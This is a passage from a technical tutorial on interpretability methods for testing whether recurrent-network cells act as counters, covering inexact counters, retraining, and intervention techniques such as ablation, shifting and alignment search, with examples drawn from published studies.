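Training can move a network away from the correct weights. El-Naggar (2024), in *What Really Counts*, started a larger ReLU network with weights that count correctly and then trained it on strings of up to four brackets. The trained network still classified every training string correctly, but only 80.7 percent of strings with 50 brackets. Its output passed through a sigmoid, which never reaches 0 or 1, so the loss was never 0 and training kept adjusting the weights. The correct weights did not change when the output could reach exactly 0 and 1 and the loss was squared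 error, but networks with that setup learned poorly from random initial weights.

### Inexact counters and cells that do not count

Exact counters are rare, so a cell can fail on very long inputs and still be a counter. If its steps are nearly equal throughout and small errors add up, it is an inexact counter. But if the steps change substantially with the count, it doesn't fit the definition, even if the network gives correct answers on short strings.

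| Observation | Verdict on "this cell is a counter" |
|---|---|
| LSTM of Weiss and colleagues accepts one b too many after n = 256 | inexact counter |
| Their GRU accepts one b too many after n = 38 | no support, since no unit's trace showed clear counting |
| Copying network writes 27 b's for 28 | inexact counter |
| Best GRU in *Counting in Language with RNNs* takes ever smaller steps | refuted |
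| One-cell LSTMs return to 0 shortly before position 1,000 | inexact counters, probably with a leak |
| One-unit ReLU networks are above 0 at position 1,000 | inexact counters with unequal steps |
| One-unit GRUs fail soon after the depth begins to fall | refuted, since the step size depends on the count |

A claim that a cell is an inexact counter should include the range of input lengths it covers, for example "accurate to within half a count on inputs of up to 200 letters". A failure at 300 letters doesn't contradict this claim, but it does refute the stronger claim that the cell counts at any length. Anyone who plans to use the network on longer inputs needs to know about the failure.

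### Inputs from another source

A line-length cell found using the text of a novel could be tested on another author's prose, the same novel wrapped at a different width, or source code. The researcher runs the same hypothesis function on the new text, converts the cell's values into counts with the OFFSET and SCALE fitted on the old text, and keeps the same error limit.

Fitting a new line to the new text would make the test easier to pass. Suppose a cell counts words, and its value falls by 0.06 at each one. In the novel, words average six characters including the space, so the fitted scale is −0.01 per character and the cell looks like an approximate character counter. The new text is a legal document in which words average eight characters. After 72 characters, the cell has counted nine words and its value has fallen by 0.54. The old scale gives an estimate of 54 characters, which is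 clearly wrong. A new fit would change the scale to −0.0075 per character and raise the estimate to 72.

After the test, the refitted scale is still useful for diagnosing what the cell responds to. Here it is three quarters of the old scale, matching the ratio between the two average word lengths (six and eight), which suggests that the cell counts words. If a change in scale has no such explanation, the cell may depend on the text's style or subject in a way that the hypothesis doesn't include.

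Some failures on new text are weak evidence about whether the cell counts. If the legal document contains a section sign that never occurred in training, the gates may respond to it unpredictably. The researcher can score lines with and without unfamiliar characters separately. If the cell fails only on lines with unfamiliar characters, it may still count familiar ones correctly, but the hypothesis has to be limited to familiar characters.

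New data can also include quantities within the training range that were left out of training. Grant and colleagues trained networks to reproduce quantities from 1 to 20, except 4, 9, 14 and 17, then included these four in the evaluation. A network that had memorised a separate response for each quantity would fail on them. This is a milder test than going beyond 20, because a network that reads ten items passes through a count of nine on the way.

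### Finding the same cell after retraining

If cell 7 counts characters in one trained network, cell 7 may do something else in a second network trained from a new random start, because the numbering of the cells is arbitrary. Swapping two cells along with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Reversing the sign of an LSTM cell also leaves it unchanged, if the weights of the cell's candidate value and its outgoing connections change sign too. A network with ten cells therefore has 2^10 × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions.

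If the researcher already has a hypothesis function, they can score every cell of the new network against it. They have to fit a new scale and offset, since each network may count in steps of a different size or direction. The scale should not change when the same network is tested on new text. Because the researcher is again searching many cells, the final score should come from text that was not used to choose the cell.

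Cells can also be matched without a hypothesis. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ran several translation networks on the same text and compared the traces of their hidden units, which they call neurons. Two of their measures use the absolute value of the correlation, so a reversed sign doesn't matter:

```
MaxCorr(i) = highest correlation of unit i with any unit of any other network
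MinCorr(i) = best match for unit i in each other network, then the lowest of these
```

If a unit's best matches in three other networks have correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, its MaxCorr is 0.95 and its MinCorr is 0.30. A high MinCorr means every other network has a similar unit. A third measure uses all the units of another network to predict the unit, so it can find a match even if that network spreads the information over many units. The fourth, SVCCA, compares weighted sums of units, which are directions in each network's state space, between two networks.

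Correlation alone can't show that two matched cells both count. Over 100 steps, even a cell that leaks 1 percent per step correlates at about 0.99 with a perfect position tracker, so each matched cell still has to be scored against the hypothesis function.

### Position neurons in 18 translation networks

Bau and colleagues trained 18 networks, each with two layers of 500 LSTM units. Fifteen learned to translate from English, three for each of five target languages, and the other three learned to reproduce English sentences. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

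The numbering of units is arbitrary and differed between networks. In the three English–Spanish networks, the unit that best detected text inside brackets or quotation marks was number 232 in one, 208 in another and 47 in the third. Signs also varied. A unit that responded to verb tense in an English–Arabic network had a correlation of 0.66 with its best match in another English–Arabic network and −0.69 with its best match in an English–French one.

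Many of the units that recurred across networks tracked the position in the sentence. In one English–Spanish network, units 464 and 342 were the top two under both MaxCorr and MinCorr. Position accounted for 92 percent of the variance in unit 464 and 88 percent in unit 342. It accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance in eight of the top ten units under MinCorr. The measures that combine many units tended to find information about the current word instead. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few units to represent, while information about a word is often spread over many.

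The 92 percent is the share of the variance that disappears when the unit's values are grouped by position. Unlike the R² for a straight line, it can be high for a curve of any shape. A unit that alternated between two values at odd and even positions would score 100 percent without being a position tracker. The recurring units clearly carry information about position, but calling them counters would require a test for equal steps.

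Setting the 50 highest-ranked of 500 units to zero lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by only 2 to 3. Zeroing the top 50 removed many kinds of information at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the position units. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the random start, since the networks differed in their training data and often in their target language. Those differences make the recurrence of position units more impressive, but the study doesn't show how often retraining on identical data would produce them.

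### Whether retrained networks count in the same way

Recent findings are mixed on whether separately trained networks learn the same solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks trained separately on many neuroscience tasks end up with effectively the same minimal solution. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same behaviour developed different internal structures depending on their random start. The networks that He and colleagues trained to track odd and even counts also differed in how many units carried the answer.

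*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compared GRUs that had learned to read a number of items and then produce equally many. Each had 128 units, and they differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. Grant trained a rotation of each network's state so that part of one state could replace the corresponding part of the other, rather than pairing individual units. If the two parts carry the same information, the receiving network should continue with the number of items that the other network's sequence requires. The transfer worked well in both directions, and as few as four dimensions were enough.

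So these GRUs held the count in compatible forms, even though their individual units need not match. But the count transferred less well between the original networks and networks that had to produce a different output, either the remainder after dividing the number of items by 4 or the number rounded to a multiple of 3. Someone who retrains a network to check a counter should therefore keep the task and the data the same.

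Networks retrained on the same task can generalise very differently. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent network with short-range attention to keep a running sum modulo 5 on sequences of up to 40 digits. At length 80, the average accuracy over seven seeds was 69 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and the standard deviation was 22 points. Adding longer-range attention in the top layer left the average about the same or slightly higher but reduced the standard deviation to between 6 and 8 points. They also tracked the size of the state's updates in some of the networks, but size alone isn't enough to tell whether networks trained from different seeds used different mechanisms or the same mechanism with different precision.

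The most informative result of retraining for a suspected counter is how many runs produce a cell that passes the original test, out of all runs, including any that failed to learn the task. A few successes don't establish that nearly every run will succeed. If all five of five runs produce a counter, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limit is 26 percent for 10 out of 10 and 14 percent for 20 out of 20.

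## Testing whether the network uses the count

A cell can match a count at every step, on long inputs and after retraining, even if the network's output doesn't depend on it. The weights that carry the cell's value to the output may be close to 0, or the output may depend on another cell that holds the same count. Traces can't settle this because they only show what a cell holds. The researcher has to intervene by changing the cell's value while the network runs, and then check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

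### Silencing, shifting and exchanging

Three interventions are common, here in order of strength. For each one, the researcher should write down the predicted output before running it.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What should follow if the network uses the cell as a counter |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | sets the cell to 0 or to its average | the network behaves as if the count were whatever that value stands for |
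| Shift by k steps | adds k × SCALE to the cell | it behaves as if k more events had occurred |
| Exchange | copies in the cell's value from another sequence | it continues with the other sequence's count |

Silencing the cell is the weakest test because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. Shifting the cell's value is a stronger test because, if the cell is a counter, we can predict the size and direction of the resulting change. We can also predict these when we exchange the cell's values between inputs, and this test doesn't depend on the fitted scale because it uses only values that the cell takes on real inputs.

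Silencing a counter by setting it to 0 doesn't remove its count, because 0 usually stands for some count. The line-length cell with an OFFSET of 0.9 and a SCALE of −0.01 holds 0.6 after 30 characters. Setting it to 0 puts the count at 90, so a network that uses the cell should break the line at once. A researcher who expected the line breaks to disappear would misread this result. Setting the cell to its average over 70-character lines, 0.55, puts the count at 35, which is five too many at the 30th character and 25 too few at the 60th. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this point about language models in general, treating every ablation (the usual word for silencing a component) as a shift whose size the researcher has not measured.

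The prediction also depends on how the researcher makes the change. If they set the cell to 0 once, it resumes counting from 0, but if they hold it at 0, the count stays at 0. In an LSTM, they should change the cell state c_t and then recompute the hidden state h_t from it. Setting only h_t to 0 hides the count for one step but leaves it intact in c_t.

Shifting neurons' values can reveal much more than silencing the neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compared the two methods in an experiment on grammatical gender, shifting neurons towards values typical of another gender. Silencing 50 selected neurons gave an error rate of 1 percent, and none of the errors were of the expected kind, the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same 50 neurons raised the error rate to 49 percent and the measure of expected errors to 37 percent. In most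 settings, silencing about 200 to 400 neurons of a layer had no effect on the output. Bau and colleagues had shown in 2018 that changing single units can alter a translation in predictable ways.

Before interpreting a result, the researcher can try the procedure on a network whose mechanism is known. The hand-built counting network in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* answers "true" if its one cell holds at least one step. Subtracting a step must change the answer to "false" on "aab", where the cell holds exactly one step, but must leave the answer unchanged on "aaaa". A shift therefore changes a yes-or-no output only when the count is near the threshold, so a test that used only strings like "aaaa" would wrongly suggest that the cell doesn't matter.

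### A proposed test on the copying network

The four-cell copying network would suit a shift well because its output length is easy to count. Shi and colleagues didn't intervene on the network. They reported only that the length cell returns to zero at the same time as the end signal, so the test described next is a proposal.

The cell falls by about 1 for each letter read, so it holds about −6 when the network has read "ababbb" and is about to write. Lowering the cell to −8 adds two steps to the count, so the network should write eight letters. Raising the cell to −4 should make the network write four. The hypothesis doesn't predict which two extra letters the network will write, because other cells hold the letters.

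The LSTM's equations also imply when the effect should appear. The rest of the network receives only tanh of the cell's value, and tanh(−6) and tanh(−8) are both within 0.00002 of −1. The first few letters should therefore stay the same, and the output should change only when the cell would normally have come close to 0. If the output changes from the first letter on, the researcher has probably altered something else.

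A shift of two is also better than a shift of one. According to the published reading, cell 2 holds 2 for this string, which has four b's and two a's. An eight-letter string that ends in b can have the same value, but a seven-letter string that ends in b can't, because the difference between its counts of a's and b's must be odd. After a shift of one, the cells' values would therefore be inconsistent about the last letter.

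A full test would shift this cell by amounts from −3 to 3 on many strings and plot the change in output length against the shift. If this cell alone determines when the network stops, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. As a control, the test would apply the same shifts to cell 2, which should change the letters but not the length.

The prediction is less clear for the full translation network, because the right length depends on which words it chooses. Shi and colleagues describe its two best length cells as contributing to the decision to stop rather than acting as a switch. In their sample sentence, the probability of stopping rose from 10^−8 to 10^−4 and then to 0.998 over successive steps. A shift should move that rise to an earlier or later word, but we can't predict from the hypothesis how many words it will move.

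### Silencing every unit in turn

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is a good example of how to design a silencing experiment. Its "number units" record whether the subject of a sentence is grammatically singular or plural, so they are not counters.

The network was an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues gave it the beginnings of sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They used 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type, singular or plural subject, and singular or plural noun between the subject and the verb. Then they repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to 0, one at a time.

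Silencing a single unit consistently brought the network close to chance on the hard sentences, in which the noun in between differs in number from the subject, for only two units. Silencing the first lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 percent for singular subjects and by less than 10 points for plural subjects. Silencing the second lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 48.0 percent for plural subjects and had little effect for singular ones. General damage would not produce this pattern, so the pattern is much better evidence than an overall drop in accuracy. Silencing the first unit had no large effect on a test set of natural sentences, so the researchers might have missed it without their constructed ones.

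They also silenced small groups of units and compared the damage with that from silencing 1,000 random groups of the same size. The equivalent test for a suspected counter is to silence each cell in turn and report where the suspected one ranks by damage. The constructed inputs should include some on which the network needs the count and some on which it doesn't.

The network may use another of its units mainly as a switch, although the unit's value climbs from the subject to the verb and then drops, and so could be mistaken for a count of the words since the subject. The unit's strongest connections lead to the gates of the two number units. While its value is positive, it pushes their forget gates open and their input gates shut, so they keep what they have stored. If the unit is mainly a switch, shifting its value by a few steps would change very little as long as the value stayed well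 above 0, even if the trace fitted a count.

### Exchanging the count between sequences

Grant and colleagues ran the most thorough exchange experiments on counting in recurrent networks. Their networks read between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and had to write one response symbol per item, followed by an end marker. The first version of the task used three kinds of item, the second used one, and the third used the same symbol for items and responses. The team trained five GRUs and five LSTMs on each version, most with 128 units, and analysed the networks that got more than 99 percent of the sequences right.

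At least two programs solve this task. The "up-down" program keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and stops at 0. The "up-up" program keeps two counts, one of items and one of responses, and stops when they are equal. Both also record the phase, which is whether the network is reading or writing. An exchange can distinguish the two programs, but tests of behaviour can't, because both programs always produce the same output.

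Suppose the network has read five items and written one response, and the researcher copies a value from a sequence with three items and two responses:

| Value copied | Value in the original sequence | New value | Responses still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 4 |
| the single count (up-down) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| items read (up-up) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| responses written (up-up) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Copying a value requires knowing where the network stores it. Copying single units had failed in one of their LSTMs, possibly because several units each hold a mixture of quantities. Suppose one unit holds the count plus the phase and another holds the count minus the phase, where the phase is 1 during writing. The two units hold 5 and 3 for a count of 4, and 2 and 0 for a count of 1. Copying only the first unit from the second case into the first gives 2 and 3, which means a count of 2.5 and a phase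 of −0.5. Copying the sum of the two units and leaving their difference alone would transfer the count correctly.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such combinations automatically. It multiplies the state h by a rotation matrix Q, exchanges some coordinates of the rotated state, and rotates back:

```
h_new = Q⁻¹ ( (1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source )
```

D is a matrix that selects the coordinates to exchange, here 16 or 64 of them. For LSTMs, h stands for h and c together. The program being tested supplies the correct continuation after each exchange, and training adjusts Q until the network produces it. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training used 10,000 exchanges, and testing used 1,000 new ones. An exchange counts as correct only if the network then gets every remaining response and the end marker right.

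The share of correct exchanges was:

| Network and value exchanged | Three kinds of item | One kind of item | Same symbol for items and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, single count | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.370 |
| GRU, items read | 0.481 | 0.606 | 0.250 |
| GRU, responses written | 0.417 | 0.477 | 0.402 |
| LSTM, single count | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| LSTM, items read | 0.542 | 0.409 | 0.860 |
| LSTM, responses written | 0.537 | 0.439 | 0.801 |

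In the first two versions, the up-down program clearly fits better. The up-up program still scores near 0.5 because the two programs predict the same result for exchanges made while both sequences are in the reading phase, when the single count equals the number of items read. These scores therefore don't mean that the up-up program is half right.

When the task uses one symbol for both phases, the GRUs learn a different solution, and neither program describes them well. In one of these GRUs, as described earlier, the state moved at a rate that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program that works this way, but its exchanges were correct only 58.1 percent of the time. In the LSTMs, the up-down program still fits best, but its lead over the other program is much smaller.

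Even when the exchanges succeed, the results don't match those of an exact counter. In one GRU, accuracy fell gradually as the counts grew and as the gap between the old and new counts widened. This may be partly because Q's training data contained more small counts than large ones. GRUs with more units tended to score higher.

### When a flexible alignment fits both programs

A rotation keeps the program's variables at right angles to one another in the network's state. Grant and colleagues also tried a more flexible method that replaces the rotation with an invertible linear map from a broad family. Changing one variable may then also change part of another's value.

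With this method, the single count scored at least 0.99 in all three versions of the task, for both types of network. That includes the GRUs trained with one symbol, which had scored 0.370 with a rotation. But the up-up program did almost as well. Its two counts scored between 0.917 and 0.989 in the GRUs and between 0.970 and 0.991 in the LSTMs. The paper suggests this is because the single count is the number of items minus the number of responses, so a linear map can build one program's variables from the other's.

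This makes a high score weaker evidence. If they had tested only the up-up program with the flexible method, a score of 0.98 would have looked like proof of two counters. The score shows that a linear map can recover the variable and that changing it controls the output, but not which program the network follows. The flexible method doesn't give every program a high score, though. The third program reached only 72.2 percent in GRUs trained with three kinds of item and 89.4 percent in those trained with one symbol. Rival programs therefore need to be tested with the same kind of map, and a large gap between their scores is more informative than a high score for one.

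More flexible maps make the evidence weaker still. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which can't do any task. When the task was to identify which person in a sentence receives something, every exchange gave the predicted result, so the map itself had evidently learned to do the task. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control here too.

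The hypothesis that one cell is a counter uses no map, only the cell itself, so a successful exchange of that cell is strong evidence for it. A failed exchange shows only that this cell alone doesn't control the count. Grant and colleagues used the flexible method to find a single direction (one weighted sum of all the units) in LSTMs trained with three kinds of item. When they exchanged that direction, the count transferred correctly 92 percent of the time.

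### Counts that are present but unused

Some of the clearest cases of a difference between the count that can be read from a network and the count it uses come from outside recurrent networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes in an image with perfect accuracy. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. They tested at each of the 12 layers whether a linear classifier could read the total from a vector, and whether swapping that vector between two images changed the network's answer.

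| Vector | Can a classifier read the total? | Does exchanging it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape patch, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Shape patch, final layers | over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary, middle layers | about 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary, final layers | over 90% accuracy | yes |

The shape patches in the final layers would pass every test described in earlier sections, yet the network does not use the count they contain. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention no longer carries information from these patches to the summary by then. They also suggest that the middle-layer summary has no effect because later layers are still writing to it. In a recurrent network, a cell may similarly matter at some steps but not at others, such as when its output gate is closed, so the researcher should intervene at several points in the sequence.

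Successful exchanges did not always transfer the exact count. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one network. When they copied the vector of one shape from an image with three shapes into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. This result fits a prediction that the answer would move towards the other image's count, but not a prediction that it would equal that count.

In a second case, Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Venkatesh (2026) found in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that a linear formula could still predict the number of words from the model's internal state, with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. One block in the 14th of the model's 16 layers changed the leading answer from 12 to 8, whether the list had 8 words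 or 15.

Silencing that block showed that it affects the answer but did not repair it. For lists of 9 to 11 words the model still answered 8, and for lists of 12 and 15 it answered 16. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, whose usual wrong answer is 14, the result depended on how Venkatesh silenced the responsible block:

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the block's output set to 0 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
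| Answer with it set to its average on lists of different words | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Venkatesh concludes that the model has the correct count but fails to express it. The evidence that it has the count is weaker than it looks from the R². Venkatesh fitted the formula to 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repeated words, so each extra word also made the prompt longer. A formula that recovered only the position of the last word would have scored just as well. The experiment does show that the model's answer doesn't follow whatever the formula recovered.

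A count that can be read from a network's internal state can also have a small influence. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, the internal count often differs from the count in the answer. Pushing the internal state of one such model along the direction that encodes the count improved its accuracy by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two sets of synthetic images.

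### Backup cells

Silencing a cell may change nothing because other cells hold the same information. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, silencing either number unit did not hurt accuracy when the verb followed the subject closely. Ten other units also encoded the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is enough for these easy sentences. Silencing those ten together lowered accuracy significantly.

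Other components may also compensate when one fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced compensation within a layer and found that a few neurons could often account for most of it, although many others changed slightly.

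Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already work against the removed one in the intact network, so removing it ends their opposition rather than triggering a response to damage. To test this, they varied one or two important neurons by measured amounts in four language models that judged statements true or false. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 components they could test, the contribution instead followed a roughly straight line with a reliable slope. Of these, 52 opposed the neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at intermediate settings fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. They tested only true-or-false judgements in language models, so counting networks may behave differently.

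Shifting a cell's value by several amounts is also a better test than silencing the cell when a second cell may serve as a backup. Suppose two cells hold the same count and the network stops according to their average. Shifting one cell by two steps changes the output length by one, and shifting both by two steps changes it by two. A slope of one half between shift size and change in output length suggests a second cell, while silencing the first cell would show only that the network performs worse.

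### Unnatural states

An intervention can put the network in a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such states are hard to avoid when exchanging the values of single units. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Every exchange gives a natural state only if the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

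This problem especially affects counters because different counts rise together. A network may have one cell that counts the characters in a line and another that counts the words. Exchanging only the character cell's value could leave the network in a state that represents a line of 60 characters and one word, a combination that almost never occurs in its training text.

The output may change as predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues construct a small network that sorts states into classes A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to a state of class B. The network then outputs A, as predicted, but in one of the two cases they work through, this output comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural state of both classes. In another example, the altered state produces the expected output in one context and an unrelated third output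 in another. They recommend reporting how far the altered states lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

An unnatural state can be harmless, for example when an edit changes only the size of a value and later parts of the network use only its sign. For a suspected counter, small shifts are safer than large ones, and it is safer to swap values between sequences at points where the network has just read the same item. A recurrent network also makes it easy to produce a natural state for comparison. The researcher can let the network read two more items and check whether it continues the same way as when the count is shifted by two.

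### Controls for an exchange

An exchange needs two controls. In the first, the researcher copies in the cell's value from a different sequence with the same count, which should not change the network's behavior. In the second, they exchange the network's whole state, and the network must then continue exactly as it would have for the other sequence. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code.

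The second control does not carry over to transformers, which can read the earlier text again. When Grant, Goodman and McClelland replaced the whole vector at the latest position after the first layer of their two-layer transformers, the networks still produced the original number of responses 96.4 percent of the time. These networks recalculate the count from the text at every step instead of storing it from one step to the next.

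*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a clear result from two language models, Qwen and Gemma, which listed matching records one by one without numbering them. The researchers replaced the internal state at one item with the state from a later item, number k. If the model uses this state to track how far it has got, the next item it lists should be number k + 1. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When the researchers copied each state back into its own place, it happened in 0 trials with Qwen and 2 with Gemma.

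*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) studied speech generators that lose count of repeated words, but its controls failed. In the model Llasa-8B, copying a state with the same count shifted the output about as much (median 0.246) as copying one with a different count (median 0.217). The copying evidently added foreign material to the state, whatever the count. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from its 2,178 runs about whether the generators use the count. Without the same-count control, the disturbance could have looked like an effect of the count.

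## When no single cell holds the count

A search for a counter often finds a cell that follows the count fairly well but with an error above the limit. The best single cell in the translation network, with an R² of 0.894, is typical. Such a cell may be a faulty counter, or it may hold part of a count that the network spreads over several cells.

The error checks described earlier can expose a leak or a miscounted symbol, which helps to separate these cases. If they find neither, the researcher can fit a linear formula that predicts the cell's errors from the other cells, then test it on new text. If the formula predicts the errors there too, the other cells probably hold the rest of the count.

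### A rotated pair of cells

Suppose a network keeps track of A, the number of a's read, and B, the number of b's read, but mixes them in two cells:

```
p =  0.8 A + 0.6 B
q = −0.6 A + 0.8 B
```

If we draw A and B as a point in a plane, p and q describe the same point with the axes rotated by about 37 degrees. On "aabab" the cells take these values:

| Item | A | B | p | q | 0.8p − 0.6q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
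| a | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 3 |

The last column equals A at every step because the two B terms cancel. Over these five steps, p has an R² of 0.92 with A, and q has an R² of 0.003. On random strings of 100 letters, the scores are 0.96 and 0.08. A researcher who ranked the cells by their individual scores would keep p and discard q, although q is needed to cancel the B term in p. Neither cell counts a's by itself, since p also rises by 0.6 at each b.

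This is a distributed code, meaning that the quantity can be read from several units together but not from any one of them. The weights 0.8 and −0.6 define a direction in the network's state space. In a simple case from ARC's largest AlgZoo network, the sum of two units is the running maximum, so both weights are 1.

An intervention has to change both cells together. To add two a's, the researcher raises p by 1.6 and lowers q by 1.2.

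### Why LSTMs tend to count in single cells

An LSTM could hold the rotated pair by keeping both forget gates at 1 and adding 0.8 to one cell and −0.6 to the other each time it reads an a. But its gates act on each cell separately, so this arrangement is worse than two separate counters in several ways.

Steps of 0.8 are harder to keep equal than steps of 1. A step of 1 only requires the input gate and candidate value to be at the ends of their ranges, where small disturbances have little effect, but a step of 0.8 requires at least one of them to stay partway through its range, where it is more sensitive to those disturbances.

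Resetting one count is also a problem. To clear A and keep B, the network would have to replace p with 0.36p + 0.48q, but a forget gate can only multiply a cell's own old value. The value of q can reach p only through tanh and the candidate, which never exceeds 1 in size, so the network can't add enough of q to p when the counts are large.

The rest of the network receives tanh of each cell. After ten b's and no a's, p is 6 and q is 8. After ten b's and two a's, they are 7.6 and 6.8. The tanh of all four numbers is within 0.00002 of 1, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same values with or without the two a's. If A had its own cell, the rest of the network would receive 0 from that cell in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

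Plain tanh networks have less reason to prefer single units. While the values stay small, tanh is almost a straight line, and the update is roughly

```
h_t = U h_{t−1} + W x_t
```

When values are small enough that tanh is nearly linear, a network's state can be rotated with almost no effect on its outputs. For any rotation Q, replacing the recurrent weights U with QUQᵀ and the input weights W with QW, and rotating the output weights to match, changes the state from h to Qh. If one version keeps a count in a single unit, almost all the rotated versions spread it over many, and little in training favors the single-unit version. The individual units matter only for larger values, where tanh curves.

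GRUs fall somewhere between the two. Their gates act on single units, but each unit's value stays between −1 and 1, so a long count may be easier to read if it is spread over several units. This would fit the traces Weiss and colleagues recorded, in which LSTMs had clear counting cells and GRUs did not.

LSTMs tend to store the count in individual units, but not always. Grant and colleagues also searched for a direction in the 20-unit LSTM where copying two promising units had failed. Exchanging the network's value along the best direction transferred the count correctly in 82.6 percent of trials, compared with 39.9 percent for copying the two units. Many of the 20 units contributed both to this direction and to the direction that recorded whether the network was reading or writing.

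The value along the count direction moved one step for each item, took an extra step at the symbol that starts the answer, and went back two steps at the first response. It then went back one step per response until it reached 0. A hypothesis function would have to include both the extra step and the two-step return.

### Finding a direction

The search for a direction replaces the single cell in the scoring procedure with a weighted sum of all the cells:

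```
fitting part:   choose w and b to minimise the sum of
                (w · c_t + b − count_t)²  +  λ × (sum of squared weights)
scoring part:   error_t = w · c_t + b − count_t
```

The λ term keeps the weights small, so the formula does not depend on tiny differences between large numbers. The researcher chooses λ on the fitting part, then fixes the weights and applies the same error limit as for a single cell.

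The data used for fitting must contain many sequences. In a network with 650 cells, a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant can usually match any 651 values exactly, so it can fit almost any hypothesis on a single sequence of that length.

A small group of cells is easier to examine than a direction through all of them. Trying every group becomes impossible as the groups get larger, since 1,000 cells form 499,500 pairs but about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten. The greedy and beam searches described earlier find good groups without trying them all. If three cells do nearly as well as the whole layer, the researcher can plot their traces and look for the quantities they mix.

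The weights that read a count can be the wrong ones for changing it. Suppose the first cell holds n + m and the second holds m, where n is the count and m is something else. Subtracting the second cell from the first gives n, so the weights are 1 and −1. If a researcher changes the cells in proportion to these weights, raising the first by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5, the difference increases by 1, but m also falls by 0.5. To add one to the count without changing m, the researcher has to raise the first cell by 1 and leave the second unchanged.

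To find the change in state that moves the count from 20 to 21, the researcher averages the network's state over all steps with a count of 20, does the same for 21, and subtracts the first average from the second. The data must include many values of m at each count, or the difference will include a change in m. In the rotated pair, the weights for reading the count are the same as the weights for changing it, because a rotation keeps the two quantities at right angles.

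Plotting the averages for all counts also tests whether the network counts along a direction. If it does, the averages are evenly spaced along a straight line. In one of the GRUs that Grant and colleagues trained, the state moved along a line as the network read items. When the network began its answer, the state jumped sideways, then moved back along a parallel line.

Networks trained on ordinary text can also store a running total as a position along a line. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) studied networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along an approximate line, and the output depended on the state's position along it. Networks of several architectures worked this way. Words contribute different amounts, so the total is not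 a count. A search over single units could easily miss it. The paper also suggests that another mechanism, not yet identified, handles phrases in which one word negates another.

### Counting by scale

Some networks keep a count that cannot be read along any single direction in their hidden state space. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 plain recurrent networks with two hidden units each on a^n b^n, with n up to 11. After two million training inputs, most had learned only to predict that each letter would repeat. One network, which they analysed, handled strings up to n = 18.

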